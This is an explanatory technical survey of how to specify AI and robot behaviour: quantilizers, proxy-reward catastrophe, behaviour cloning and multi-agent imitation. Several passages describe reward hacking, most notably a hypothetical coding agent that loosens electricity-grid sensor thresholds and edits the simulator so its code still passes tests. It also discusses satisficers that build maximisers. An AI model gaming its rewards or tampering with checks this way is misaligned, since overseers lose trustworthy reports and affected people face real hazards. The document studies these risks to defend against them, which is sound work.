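Averages cause the same difficulty for language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that maximises one quality of a model's answers, such as helpfulness, while keeping others above a threshold. The harmlessness threshold of −12 came from an experiment with scores between −36 and 0, in which GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or more to be harmless. But the method applies the threshold to the expected score, so a model would meet it if half its answers scored −2 and the other half −22, well below the level that the experiment supports. The method also maximises helpfulness, so it satisfices on only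 some of its criteria.

### Quantilizers

A designer who doesn't know which outcomes to accept may still know whose behaviour to trust. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed an agent called a quantilizer that uses this knowledge. It ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by expected utility and draws one at random from the best fraction $q$ (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The base distribution might give each action the probability that a person would take it, usually estimated from recordings. With $q=1$ the agent samples from the whole base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the best action in it.

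Drawing from the best tenth makes the actions in that tenth ten times as likely as before and removes the others. In general, if $B(a)$ is the probability of an action in the base and $P_q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, then for any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$P_q(a)\le\frac{B(a)}{q},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_a P_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a B(a)\,c(a)$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of its base distribution, even if nobody has told it what counts as harm. Suppose 1% of human couriers' delivery plans block a fire exit, and the robot's utility counts only speed. If blocking the exit saves time, a maximiser may do it on every run. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ does it on at most 10% of runs. With $q=0.01$ the limit is 100%, so it gives no protection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering $q$ appears to improve performance while raising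 the risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

The bound requires the hidden cost to be small on average in the base, and it fails if hidden benefits can offset hidden harms. If half of the couriers' plans do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm, the average is zero and the base looks harmless. But if the harmful half is faster, a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ chooses only harmful plans. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that if the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only an exact copy of the base has any guarantee.

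Good actions also have to be common enough in the base, because the limit applies to successes as well as harms. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a program that tries to fill in Sudoku puzzles as a person would, but hardly ever solves one. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ succeeds at most once in 1,000.

Repeated decisions weaken the protection. If the robot quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with $q=0.5$, a particular sequence of actions can become $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the method's known weaknesses. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequential decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so planning is not fundamentally harder than in ordinary optimisation.

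Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards, using recordings of human players as the base. A car that had to climb a hill to a finishing line received a reward for being far to the right, and a one-legged hopper received one for leaning forward. A pinball program received the game's usual score, but Carey counted it as a failure if the program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely. The agents that maximised these rewards all exploited them; the hopper, for instance, leaned forward and fell over.

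Quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the true measure in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, they did clearly better on the hopper task with $q=0.01$ but somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applies. The experiments therefore support staying close to human behaviour more than they support picking out the best of it.

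### Why maximising a slightly wrong objective does harm

Settling for less than the highest score would be wasteful if the score captured everything the designer wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses what happens when an agent maximises a proxy, a reward for outcomes that only approximates the designer's true preferences.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained, random policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A very capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to suit that reward, and the designer would find almost none of the resulting worlds acceptable. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold somewhere between these two outcomes. On this account, the danger comes from competence. In one of their examples,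 a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent acting at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

The designer can close each such loophole after finding it. The main theorem concerns how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward to be safe from the start. The number of bits is at least

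$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\;D\big(\mathrm{Bern}(v)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(u)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$, where $v$ is the safety threshold, and $u$ is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an unrelated objective. $\alpha$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. $\alpha$ matters because most safe outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many safe ones.

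With $v=0.5$, $u=0.001$ and $\alpha$ equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. But for the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes to specify one safe outcome, and millions or billions of such outcomes. These estimates are rough, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome gives no information about that of another. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but still none between groups. A reward model that generalised more broadly from human judgements might need far less information. The theorem further assumes that the designer finalises the proxy before the agent starts. Marklund and colleagues see continual correction during the task as a possible remedy.

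Their other remedy is to limit optimisation. They prove that, however little information the designer can provide, optimising some proxy with some positive amount of pressure does better than an uninformed policy, as long as uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. The proof shows that a suitable amount exists but not how to find it.

Marklund and colleagues limit the pressure with a penalty on the KL divergence from the uninformed policies, much as a designer might keep an agent near an ideal distribution. Unlike a quantilizer, such a penalty puts no fixed cap on any action. Suppose that blocking the fire exit raises the proxy, multiplied by the optimisation pressure, by 5. The agent then blocks it with probability

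$$\frac{0.01\,e^{5}}{0.01\,e^{5}+0.99}\approx 0.60$$

compared with at most 0.10 for the quantilizer with $q=0.1$.

### Extreme plans that are good enough

A range doesn't rule out an extreme plan whose outcome falls inside it. If the electricity company asks for at most five outages a year instead of as few as possible, loosening the sensor thresholds still satisfies the request. MIRI also objects that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising is a very effective way to exceed a minimum.

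An upper limit solves part of the problem. Dima and colleagues treat satisficing as the special case in which the acceptable range extends to the highest achievable value, so a maximiser stays within it. If the range is 18 to 22 parcels, a maximiser that delivers 30 has failed. But the limit applies only to what the designer measures, so a robot can still deliver 20 parcels while blocking a fire exit.

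Dima and colleagues also argue that a random choice among adequate actions is very unlikely to pick one that is harmful in some special way. This is convincing if most adequate actions are ordinary. If nine in ten adequate plans begin with the robot taking control of the lifts, a random choice will usually pick one of those plans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution in its analysis of power-seeking. A uniform distribution gives a routine plan the same probability as a plan that no person would consider.

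A stronger reply is possible if the base distribution is drawn from human behaviour. MIRI points out that maximising may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If couriers hand their work to an optimising program in one of every 10,000 plans, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ will choose such a plan at most once in 1,000 times. The reply is weaker if the base distribution comes from software engineers, who use optimising programs all the time.

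Even a rare handover can matter, because it may be permanent. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. If each plan has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a handover, the chance of at least one over 1,000 independent plans is about 63%, and the cap does not apply to what the new agent does afterwards.

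## Turning recorded robot data into a specification

A quantilizer's base distribution usually comes from recordings of people, but recordings can also supply the whole specification. A designer can record couriers who do the job acceptably and fit a distribution to what they did, instead of writing down that a robot should drive fast on 80% of its dry-floor runs. The designer still makes several decisions when turning the recordings into a policy, and each one changes what the robot does.

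### From a log to a behaviour model

Gagliardi and Russo (2020), in *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets*, start from data logged during 100 test drives of a Toyota Prius past a junction in Dublin where cars merge onto a highway. They recorded the car's position and speed about four times a second over a 300-metre stretch.

The designer must first judge which signals to use. Gagliardi and Russo kept the car's position as the state and its speed as the action. Any policy fitted to these two signals chooses a speed from the position alone, so it can't react to other traffic, even if the drivers did.

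Gagliardi and Russo then chose to imitate the 20 drives with the lowest jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because low jerk usually means a comfortable ride. The cut-off was an average jerk of 0.16. As in satisficing, they set a sufficient level for a score, but they applied it to the recordings instead of to the agent's choices.

The designer then builds the behaviour model, a probabilistic model of how the drivers acted. In this example, it gives how often each speed occurred at each position in the 20 selected drives. The designer decides how finely to divide the positions and speeds and what probability to give to combinations that never occurred. Finally, the designer chooses a method for computing a policy from the model.

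A log also needs checking before anyone selects runs from it. The robot learning survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dropped cup and a frozen camera can both make a run fail, but only the dropped cup is evidence about the robot's behaviour. It also recommends marking the parts of a run in which a person took over from the robot. Otherwise, the training program treats the person's corrections as the robot's own behaviour.

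### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to get a policy is behaviour cloning, which fits one directly to recorded pairs of situation and action. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the procedure: collect recordings, choose a family of policies with adjustable parameters $\theta$, choose a loss function, and minimise it. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is

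$$L(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, so the couriers' 80 fast runs out of 100 again give a policy that drives fast 80% of the time. The loss is then 0.50, and it can't go lower because the couriers themselves varied.

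In general, the expected loss in behaviour cloning is the entropy of the demonstrators' actions plus the divergence KL(demonstrators ‖ policy) between the two action distributions, both averaged over the situations the demonstrators visited. Behaviour cloning therefore also matches a distribution, but only one action at a time.

For continuous actions such as steering angles, designers often use the squared error instead. The best single prediction is then the average of the recorded actions. The average works if the drivers all steered roughly the same way, but fails badly if they made different choices.

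An adaptive agent needs one policy per operating mode, so the designer also has to label each recording with its environment. The designer can then estimate the policy and slip rate for one mode from the dry-floor recordings, and for the other from the wet-floor recordings. If the designer pools equal numbers of unlabelled recordings from both floors, the fitted policy drives fast 45% of the time on either floor, which matches neither desired mode.

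Giving the policy the speed of the previous run as an extra input makes matters worse. The couriers knew which floor they were on, so a slow run in the recordings is a sign of a wet floor, and they drove fast on only 23% of the runs that followed a slow one. A cloned robot would apply this pattern to its own slow runs, even though it chose their speed at random. It would then be treating its own actions as evidence about the floor, an error that the Bayesian control rule avoids.

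### How small errors grow

Behaviour cloning learns only from situations the demonstrators visited, so a small mistake can take the robot into a situation the recordings don't contain. Its next action is then partly a guess and may take it further from the recorded situations, a problem called compounding error.

If the robot has a 1% chance per step of leaving the recorded situations, only 37% of 100-step runs stay within them throughout. How much time the robot spends outside them depends on whether it can return. Suppose the chance of leaving is 0.1% per step and the robot never returns. It then spends on average about 5 steps of a 100-step run outside the recorded situations, but 19 steps of a 200-step run, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the time outside. If the robot always returned after one step, doubling the length would only double that time.

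Ross and Bagnell's classical worst-case bound (2010) has the same form. If the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the demonstrators encountered, and each step can add at most 1 to the loss, a run of $T$ steps loses at most about $\varepsilon T^2$. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), work from 2020 proved that this quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can question the demonstrator.

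The bound treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, but longer recordings also contain more examples. If the policy applies the same rule at every step, doubling the length of each recording doubles the data about that rule. The error per step may then halve, which leaves the expected number of mistakes per run unchanged. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved more generally that, for cloning with the logarithmic loss, the number of recordings required need not grow with the length of the run, provided that the total score of a run stays within a fixed range and the family of policies is simple enough to learn.

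Their result assumes that the family contains the demonstrator's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested a case where this assumption fails because the learner observes only part of the environment. The error of behaviour cloning grew strongly with the length of the run, whereas Foster and colleagues had found little growth on similar tasks with a suitable family. The growth is therefore probably due more to a policy that can't represent what the demonstrator did than to a shortage of recordings. If so, recording more runs can't make up for leaving out a needed signal, such as the camera that shows how crowded the corridor is.

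Because its actions are continuous, a robot arm almost never repeats a recorded movement exactly, so how fast small deviations grow also matters. If each step doubles the deviation, an error of 1 millimetre becomes about a metre after ten steps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error can grow as $2^T$ over $T$ steps, even when the policy meets a standard bound on its error in the recorded situations.

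To reduce compounding error, many robot policies use action chunking, which means that they choose several actions at once and carry them out before looking again. The benefit seems to come from predicting actions from past states. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* shows that a policy that decides at every step from an older state instead of the latest one reduces compounding error by exactly as much. This counts against the usual explanation, described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), that the robot makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to react wrongly to an unfamiliar situation. A robot that predicts from past states is also slower to react to its latest deviation.

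Action chunking works best where errors die out on their own. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured how errors spread from individual states, both when the robot completed its chunk and when it replanned. Few states were clearly stable. Among states with conclusive measurements, errors often grew. The paper concludes that designers should train recovery explicitly instead of expecting it to emerge from ordinary imitation.

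The motor controller also affects the failure rate. Many robots have a controller that pulls each joint towards the commanded position like a spring with a damper. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) proves bounds on the failure rate that are tightest for a soft spring with strong damping and loosest for a stiff spring with weak damping. Two robots can therefore have the same loss on held-out recordings but fail at different rates.

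The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot runs its current policy, an expert labels the states it reached with the right actions, and the designer adds these labels to the data and retrains the policy. In effect, the expert extends the specification to the states the robot reaches. This takes a lot of the expert's time, so in some versions the expert helps only when the policy is uncertain, and in others a person takes over when the robot performs poorly.

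### Matching recorded trajectories

In *Model-based Imitation Learning by Probabilistic Trajectory Matching*, Englert, Paraschos and colleagues (2013) keep only the recorded states, such as joint positions and velocities, and search for actions that take the robot through similar states. Because they don't copy the recorded actions, the demonstrator can have a different body or stronger motors than the robot.

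At each time step, they calculate the mean and covariance of the recorded states, which define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. They treat the time steps as independent, so the divergence between the two trajectory distributions is a sum:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p_t^{\text{demonstrator}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{robot}}\big)$$

To predict the robot's distribution, the algorithm fits a Gaussian process, which models how the robot responds to motor commands and gives a margin of error for each prediction. It then adjusts the policy until the predicted trajectories match the recorded ones, runs the policy on the robot, adds the new data to the model, and repeats.

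The demonstrators' spread is part of the target, so a robot that is more precise than its teachers can diverge from the target more than one that is less precise. Suppose that the demonstrators' hands vary around the average path with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A robot that follows the same average path with a standard deviation of 10 cm has a divergence of 0.32 nats per step, while one with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm has a divergence of 0.81. The designer has to decide whether the demonstrators' variation was part of the wanted behaviour or merely unsteadiness.

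Englert and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated double pendulum, two linked rods with a motor at each joint, which had to swing up and balance. They supplied five demonstrations and repeated the learning ten times. Trajectory matching reached a success rate of about 95% after 33 seconds of experience, while the same learning algorithm with a hand-written cost function needed about 50 seconds. They explain that with the hand-written cost, the robot has to discover a good trajectory for itself. The demonstrations lasted 2.5 seconds each, so if the 33 seconds exclude them, counting them would add 12.5 seconds and remove most of the advantage.

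They also tested it on a real arm whose motors pull on cables and springs, which makes it hard to model by hand. The arm had to use a table-tennis racket to hit a ball hanging from a string. After three demonstrations by remote control, it hit the ball reliably from the third trial onwards, using at most 40 seconds of data in total. They didn't try behaviour cloning on either task, so the experiments don't show how much better it is to match trajectories than actions.

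### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

Recordings often contain several good ways of doing a task. Suppose about half of the couriers pass a pillar on the left and about half on the right, while faulty records or near misses put 1% of the runs in the middle. Suppose also that the robot's policy can produce only one cluster of paths, either a wide one centred on the pillar or a narrow one to its left.

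| | Left | Into the pillar | Right | Divergence, couriers first | Divergence, robot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | – | – |
| Wide cluster | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Narrow cluster on the left | 94% | 5% | 1% | 1.60 | 0.64 |

Forward KL (couriers first) selects the wide cluster, even though that cluster hits the pillar on 40% of runs, because the narrow cluster almost never goes right. Reverse KL (robot first) selects the narrow cluster because the couriers hardly ever hit the pillar.

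*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) argues for reverse KL on these grounds. In its smallest test, a demonstrator chooses actions $a$ and $b$ equally often and never chooses $c$. The learner can adopt a policy for $a$, a policy for $b$, or a mixture of all three actions. Reverse KL selects the policy for $a$, and forward KL selects the mixture. A test on a 3-by-3 grid with an undesirable centre square showed the same pattern.

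Training a policy step by step, instead of comparing every candidate, reduced the advantage. The learner then chose $c$ with probability 0.17 under reverse KL and 0.22 under forward KL. It mostly chose one of the demonstrator's actions, but it still sometimes chose $c$, which the demonstrator avoided.

Committing to one side is right only if the alternatives are interchangeable. If the designer wants the robot to drive fast on 80% of runs and slowly on the rest, a policy with limited flexibility may drop the slow runs under reverse KL. The recordings don't show whether the alternatives are interchangeable, so the designer has to decide.

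A policy flexible enough to represent routes on both sides of the pillar avoids the dilemma, because it can match the couriers under either order. Gao and colleagues describe several such policies. Some turn random noise into a sequence of actions, so different noise can lead to different routes. Another kind learns a function that scores demonstrated actions above others, then searches for the best-scoring action while running. On an insertion task with a tolerance of 1 millimetre, this kind succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a policy trained on squared error. Even a flexible policy can hit the pillar if it switches routes halfway, so it has to keep to one route, like an agent that draws its operating mode once at the entrance.

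Englert and colleagues' method would fail at the pillar under either order. It summarises the recorded states at each time step with a single Gaussian. If the couriers split evenly, that Gaussian is centred on the pillar, so the specification is already wrong before anyone computes a policy.

### Recordings as the ideal distribution

Gagliardi and Russo use their selected drives as the ideal distribution in fully probabilistic design. The recordings supply both the policy $P^I$ and the response $Q^I$ of the environment. Separate data describe how the controlled system really responds. The designer then adds limits on its actions, which the recorded runs need not have respected. The resulting policy is

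$$P_t(a\mid s)\;\propto\;P^I(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(-d_t(a,s)-\sum_j\lambda_j h_j(a)\Big)$$

Here $d_t$ is the penalty from the backward recursion, each $h_j$ is a quantity whose average the designer limits, and the algorithm finds the values of $\lambda_j$ that keep the policy within those limits. Suppose the couriers drove fast 80% of the time on a dry floor, but the new robot's motor overheats if it drives fast on more than half of its runs. If the robot otherwise responds as in the recordings, $\lambda=\ln 4$ reduces the 80% to 50%. If the couriers had driven fast only 40% of the time, $\lambda$ would be zero and the limit would not change the policy.

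This route can also correct a mistake that cloning would copy. Suppose that couriers made 50 fast and 50 slow runs on a wet floor, and slipped on 20 of the fast runs but none of the slow ones. The designer deletes the runs with slips, leaving 30 fast and 50 slow. A clone drives fast 37.5% of the time and slips on 15% of its runs, although no recording it learned from contains a slip. The same selection makes slips rare in the ideal distribution, but the real floor still causes them on 40% of fast runs. If the designer sets the ideal slip probability to 1%, the penalty for this mismatch reduces fast driving to about 16% and slips to about 6%. At 0.1%, the robot drives fast only 7% of the time. The probability the designer chooses for an event missing from the recordings can therefore matter as much as the recordings do.

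In the highway example, Gagliardi and Russo required the average speed at each position to equal the recorded average. They also required the variance to be four times the recorded variance, so that the car would rely less on the examples. The computed policy's average speed profile overlapped the recorded one, but the requirement on the average guaranteed this, and the test was a calculation, not a drive in traffic. It also hardly tests transfer from one system to another, because the recorded data come from the same car. With the published coefficients, the immediate penalty 100 metres into the stretch differs by less than 0.01 between speeds of 5 and 20 metres per second.

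Ferrentino, Chiacchio and Russo (2021), in *Discrete fully probabilistic design*, test the transfer more directly. They simulated 100 runs in which a conventional controller swung a small pendulum upright. The task was to balance a pendulum with twice the mass and twice the length. To learn how this larger pendulum responds, they applied various torques to it. They expressed each torque as a fraction of the maximum for that pendulum, so that torques for the two pendulums were on the same scale.

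They then divided position, velocity and torque into small intervals and counted how often each combination occurred. The computed policy balanced the larger pendulum, even when they limited the motor to half its maximum torque. With the weight at the end of the rod, holding this pendulum horizontal takes about 3.9 newton-metres. The limit was 5.75, so the motor could still lift the pendulum directly. They show individual runs but don't report a success rate.

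They also report that a policy exported from the small pendulum fails on the large one. But they describe the plotted comparison in two incompatible ways, one of which is that it shows the new policy running on the small pendulum. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that copying the policy would fail. When running the policy, they always applied its most probable torque instead of sampling one. This may help the pendulum balance, but it no longer reproduces the computed distribution.

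The limits in both papers apply to actions. Gagliardi and Russo leave limits on states to future work, so a designer can cap the car's speed this way but not its probability of being in the wrong place.

### What recordings leave out

A behaviour may be missing from the recordings because it is forbidden or because the demonstrators had no occasion for it. In 100 recordings, no courier drives backwards down the corridor or brakes for a child, but the robot must avoid driving backwards and be ready to brake. More recordings help only slowly. If couriers do something on 3% of runs, there is still about a 5% chance that it won't appear in 100 recordings.

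Where the recordings contain no data, Ferrentino and colleagues treat every action and every next state as equally likely. Their grid has about 900 states and 40 torques, or 36,000 combinations, so gaps are hard to avoid. In a state that the small pendulum never visited, a torque whose effect on the large pendulum is known and certain gets an immediate penalty of $\ln 900\approx 6.8$, because the ideal response is uniform over all 900 states. If nobody has tried the torque on the large pendulum either, both responses are uniform and the immediate penalty is zero. Unless later penalties outweigh this difference, untested actions get a lower total penalty in the states where the examples give no guidance.

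Recordings also don't show which habits were mistakes. If couriers block the fire exit on 1% of runs, behaviour cloning reproduces this at about the same rate. If they block it on every run because a shelf stands in the way, the habit looks like a requirement. Selecting only the best runs can't remove a mistake that occurs in all of them, so a designer has to forbid it separately or collect corrections.

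### Selecting data for large robot policies

Large robot policies learn from many robots, tasks and operators, so nobody can examine every run. Gao and colleagues describe common ways of selecting this data as of October 2026, but don't recommend a single rule for all purposes. Designers usually remove failed runs before cloning, though a failed run may still contain a well-executed segment to imitate. Designers can also use complete failures to train a program that recognises success. The RoboMIND collection contains 107,000 remote-controlled runs and another 5,000 real failures labelled with their causes. These labels provide some of the information about mistakes that successful runs lack.

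Some datasets consist mostly of generated runs. MimicGen adapts about 200 human demonstrations to new object positions, tries the results in simulation, and keeps the successful ones, which gives more than 50,000 runs over 18 tasks. Keeping only successes leaves the policy with fewer examples of harder situations. If attempts succeed 90% of the time with an object in the middle of the table and 30% of the time at the edge, equal numbers of attempts at each position give a dataset in which three quarters of the runs have the object in the middle. DreamGen (2025) generates videos of robots and infers the actions from them. It evaluates the data by how well the trained policies perform, without checking each generated run.

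The mix of training data matters as well as how it is filtered. The large 2025 policy $\pi_{0.5}$ was trained on web images and text as well as robot data. Removing the web data made little difference on familiar household tasks but reduced success with unfamiliar kinds of objects. A data-collection study cited by Gao and colleagues suggests recording new rooms and objects once further repetitions in the same conditions add little.

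Designers can also weight runs instead of deleting them. Sirius uses the record of human interventions to set the weight of each part of a run. Gammelli and colleagues describe two methods that use a reward. One keeps only the runs with the highest total reward, and the other weights each action by how much better it is than the average action in the same situation. If such a method gives the couriers' slow runs three times the weight of their fast ones, the cloned robot drives fast 57% of the time instead of 80%. The robot then no longer reproduces the couriers' mix of speeds, and whether that is an improvement depends on the reward used to set the weights.

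## Strategic equilibrium as a specification for several agents

A policy fitted to recordings works only if the rest of the world responds to the policy as it responded to the demonstrators. Other drivers or robots may respond differently because, unlike a wet floor, they have interests of their own and can learn how the policy behaves. If a robot always gives way, people who notice this may stop giving way to it. A designer who wants several agents to behave well together therefore has to consider what each could gain by behaving differently. An equilibrium is a joint behaviour from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Ortega lists the equilibria of games among the possible sources of operating modes.

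### Two drivers at a crossing

Two drivers reach a crossing at the same time, and each can go or yield. If both go, they collide and each gets −10 points. A driver who goes alone gets 2, and a driver who yields gets 0.

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies:

$$V_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\;\ge\;V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i'$$

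Here $V_i$ is player $i$'s expected total payoff and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other players' policies. The crossing has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes and the other always yields. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/6. If the other driver goes with probability $p$, going earns $-10p+2(1-p)=2-12p$ on average. At $p=1/6$ this is zero, the same as yielding, so neither driver has a reason to change.

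A traffic light can do better by showing green to one driver, chosen at random, and red to the other. The driver with the green light expects the other to yield, so going earns 2 points and yielding earns 0. The driver with the red light expects the other to go, so yielding earns 0 and going earns −10. Both therefore obey the light, and each earns 1 point on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which a common source recommends an action to each player and no player gains by departing from the recommendation.

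If a designer records these drivers but not the light, behaviour cloning produces a policy for each driver that goes half the time. Two such policies acting independently collide in a quarter of their meetings. Two adaptive agents have the same problem if each tosses its own coin to choose between the modes "I go first" and "you go first". Letting the agents observe the light solves the problem in both cases. Obeying it is then also a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the light is part of the state.

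McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, allow the players to make mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, though not always, and their expectations take the others' mistakes into account. The most common version is the logit form:

$$P_i(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u_i(b)}}$$

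Here $u_i(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$, given how the others actually behave, and $\lambda$ is the player's precision. At $\lambda=0$ the players choose at random, and as $\lambda$ grows their behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. With no light and $\lambda=1$, there is an equilibrium in which both drivers behave alike, each going 25.6% of the time. In another equilibrium at this precision, one driver goes 88% of the time and the other almost never goes.

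| Behaviour of both drivers | Each goes | Collisions | Average points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, always obeyed | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| Nash equilibrium with random choices | 16.7% | 2.8% | 0 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, $\lambda=1$ | 25.6% | 6.5% | −0.27 |
| Clones that cannot see the light | 50% | 25% | −2 |

### Creeping over the line

Now suppose that the drivers meet at 100 lights in a row, and that a driver at a red light can creep over the line before deciding whether to go. Nobody creeps in the recordings. If somebody had crept, the driver with the green light would have gone anyway, so creeping would have gained nothing.

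A copy trained on these recordings has no example of a car over the line. Suppose its designer made it brake whenever it meets something unfamiliar. A driver at a red light can then creep over the line, wait for the copy to brake, and drive through, earning 2 points instead of 0. A driver who does this at every red light earns 200 points over the 100 crossings, while an obedient one earns about 100. As long as everyone obeys the light, the copy behaves exactly like the recorded drivers, and more recordings of obedient drivers would not reveal the problem.

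The copy is exploitable because it defaults to caution. Driving through is worthwhile only if the copy brakes more than five times in six. If the copy braked only half the time in unfamiliar situations, driving through would lose 4 points on average. A designer may still prefer a copy that always brakes in those situations, since random braking deters creeping by risking a collision.

### The value gap and the regret gap

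Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, measure these two aspects of a copy separately. They consider a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns to recommend actions from recordings of an expert mediator. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be agent $i$'s expected total payoff when everyone follows mediator $\sigma$, and $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$ its payoff when it alone replaces some recommendations according to a rule $\phi_i$. With $\sigma_E$ as the expert,

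$$\text{value gap}=\max_i\,\big[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

$$R(\sigma)=\max_i\max_{\phi_i}\,\big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)-J_i(\sigma)\big],\qquad \text{regret gap}=R(\sigma)-R(\sigma_E)$$

The value gap is the most that any agent loses under the copy if everyone obeys. The regret $R$ is the most that any agent can gain by disobeying. For the copy that brakes, the value gap is 0 and the regret gap is 100.

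A small regret gap preserves a correlated equilibrium. If nobody can gain more than $\delta_1$ by disobeying the expert, and the regret gap is at most $\delta_2$, then nobody can gain more than $\delta_1+\delta_2$ by disobeying the copy. This follows from the definitions.

A zero value gap gives no such guarantee. Tang and colleagues prove this with a game of $H$ steps in which two players share the same payoff and the expert leads them along a path without rewards. If the first player deviates at the start, the game reaches a state that never occurs in the recordings. There, the expert would recommend an action to the second player that closes off a chain of rewards, but the copy recommends one that leaves it open. The first player can therefore gain $H-2$ points by deviating twice, even though the copy matches the expert in every state the expert visits.

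The two players share their payoff, so this deviation benefits both. The example therefore proves that the copy is not an equilibrium, but it does not prove that leaving the equilibrium does harm. The creeping driver is a worse case, because the driver who brakes loses the 2 points that the other gains.

Agents can also lose value when the regret gap is zero. Suppose a copy of the traffic light always lets the driver on the main road go first. Nobody gains by disobeying, but the driver on the side road now earns nothing instead of 1 point per crossing. Tang and colleagues prove that the value gap must also be zero under a demanding condition, which is that the regret gap is zero for every possible payoff function when agents may deviate in any way. With a single agent, the two gaps are equal.

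### What the recordings have to cover

To bound the regret gap, a designer needs to know how the expert would respond to deviations. The simplest assumption is that the recordings cover every state. If each state makes up at least a share $\beta$ of the recorded steps, Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap of behaviour cloning is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,u\,H}{\beta}$$

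where $\varepsilon$ is the average copying error and $u$ limits how much a single action can change an agent's later payoff. If the rarest state makes up one step in 1,000, the bound is 1,000 times the one for a copy that is equally accurate everywhere.

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same bound, although for a single agent it handles long tasks better because the agent can practise. By practising, the copy learns where its own actions lead, but not what the expert would have done after another agent's deviation. A second algorithm by Tang and colleagues, MALICE, removes the factor $1/\beta$ by giving more weight to recorded states that deviations would make common, but it still needs every state to appear in the recordings.

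Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, require less coverage. They study two-player games with opposite payoffs and measure exploitability by the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Their guarantee for behaviour cloning depends only on states that a player could reach with a best response to the copy. Behaviour cloning works well if each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's. Otherwise, the recordings may lack information needed to find an equilibrium. They construct a game in which no method that relies on recordings alone can find one, even with unlimited recordings and full knowledge of how actions change the state.

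This left open whether it is enough to cover the states reached by best responses to the expert. In the crossing example, suppose creeping now incurs a fine of 1 point. Against the recorded drivers, creeping then only loses points, so a sensible driver would never do it and the recordings might not need to include it. But against the copy that brakes, a creeping driver still gains 1 point at each red light.

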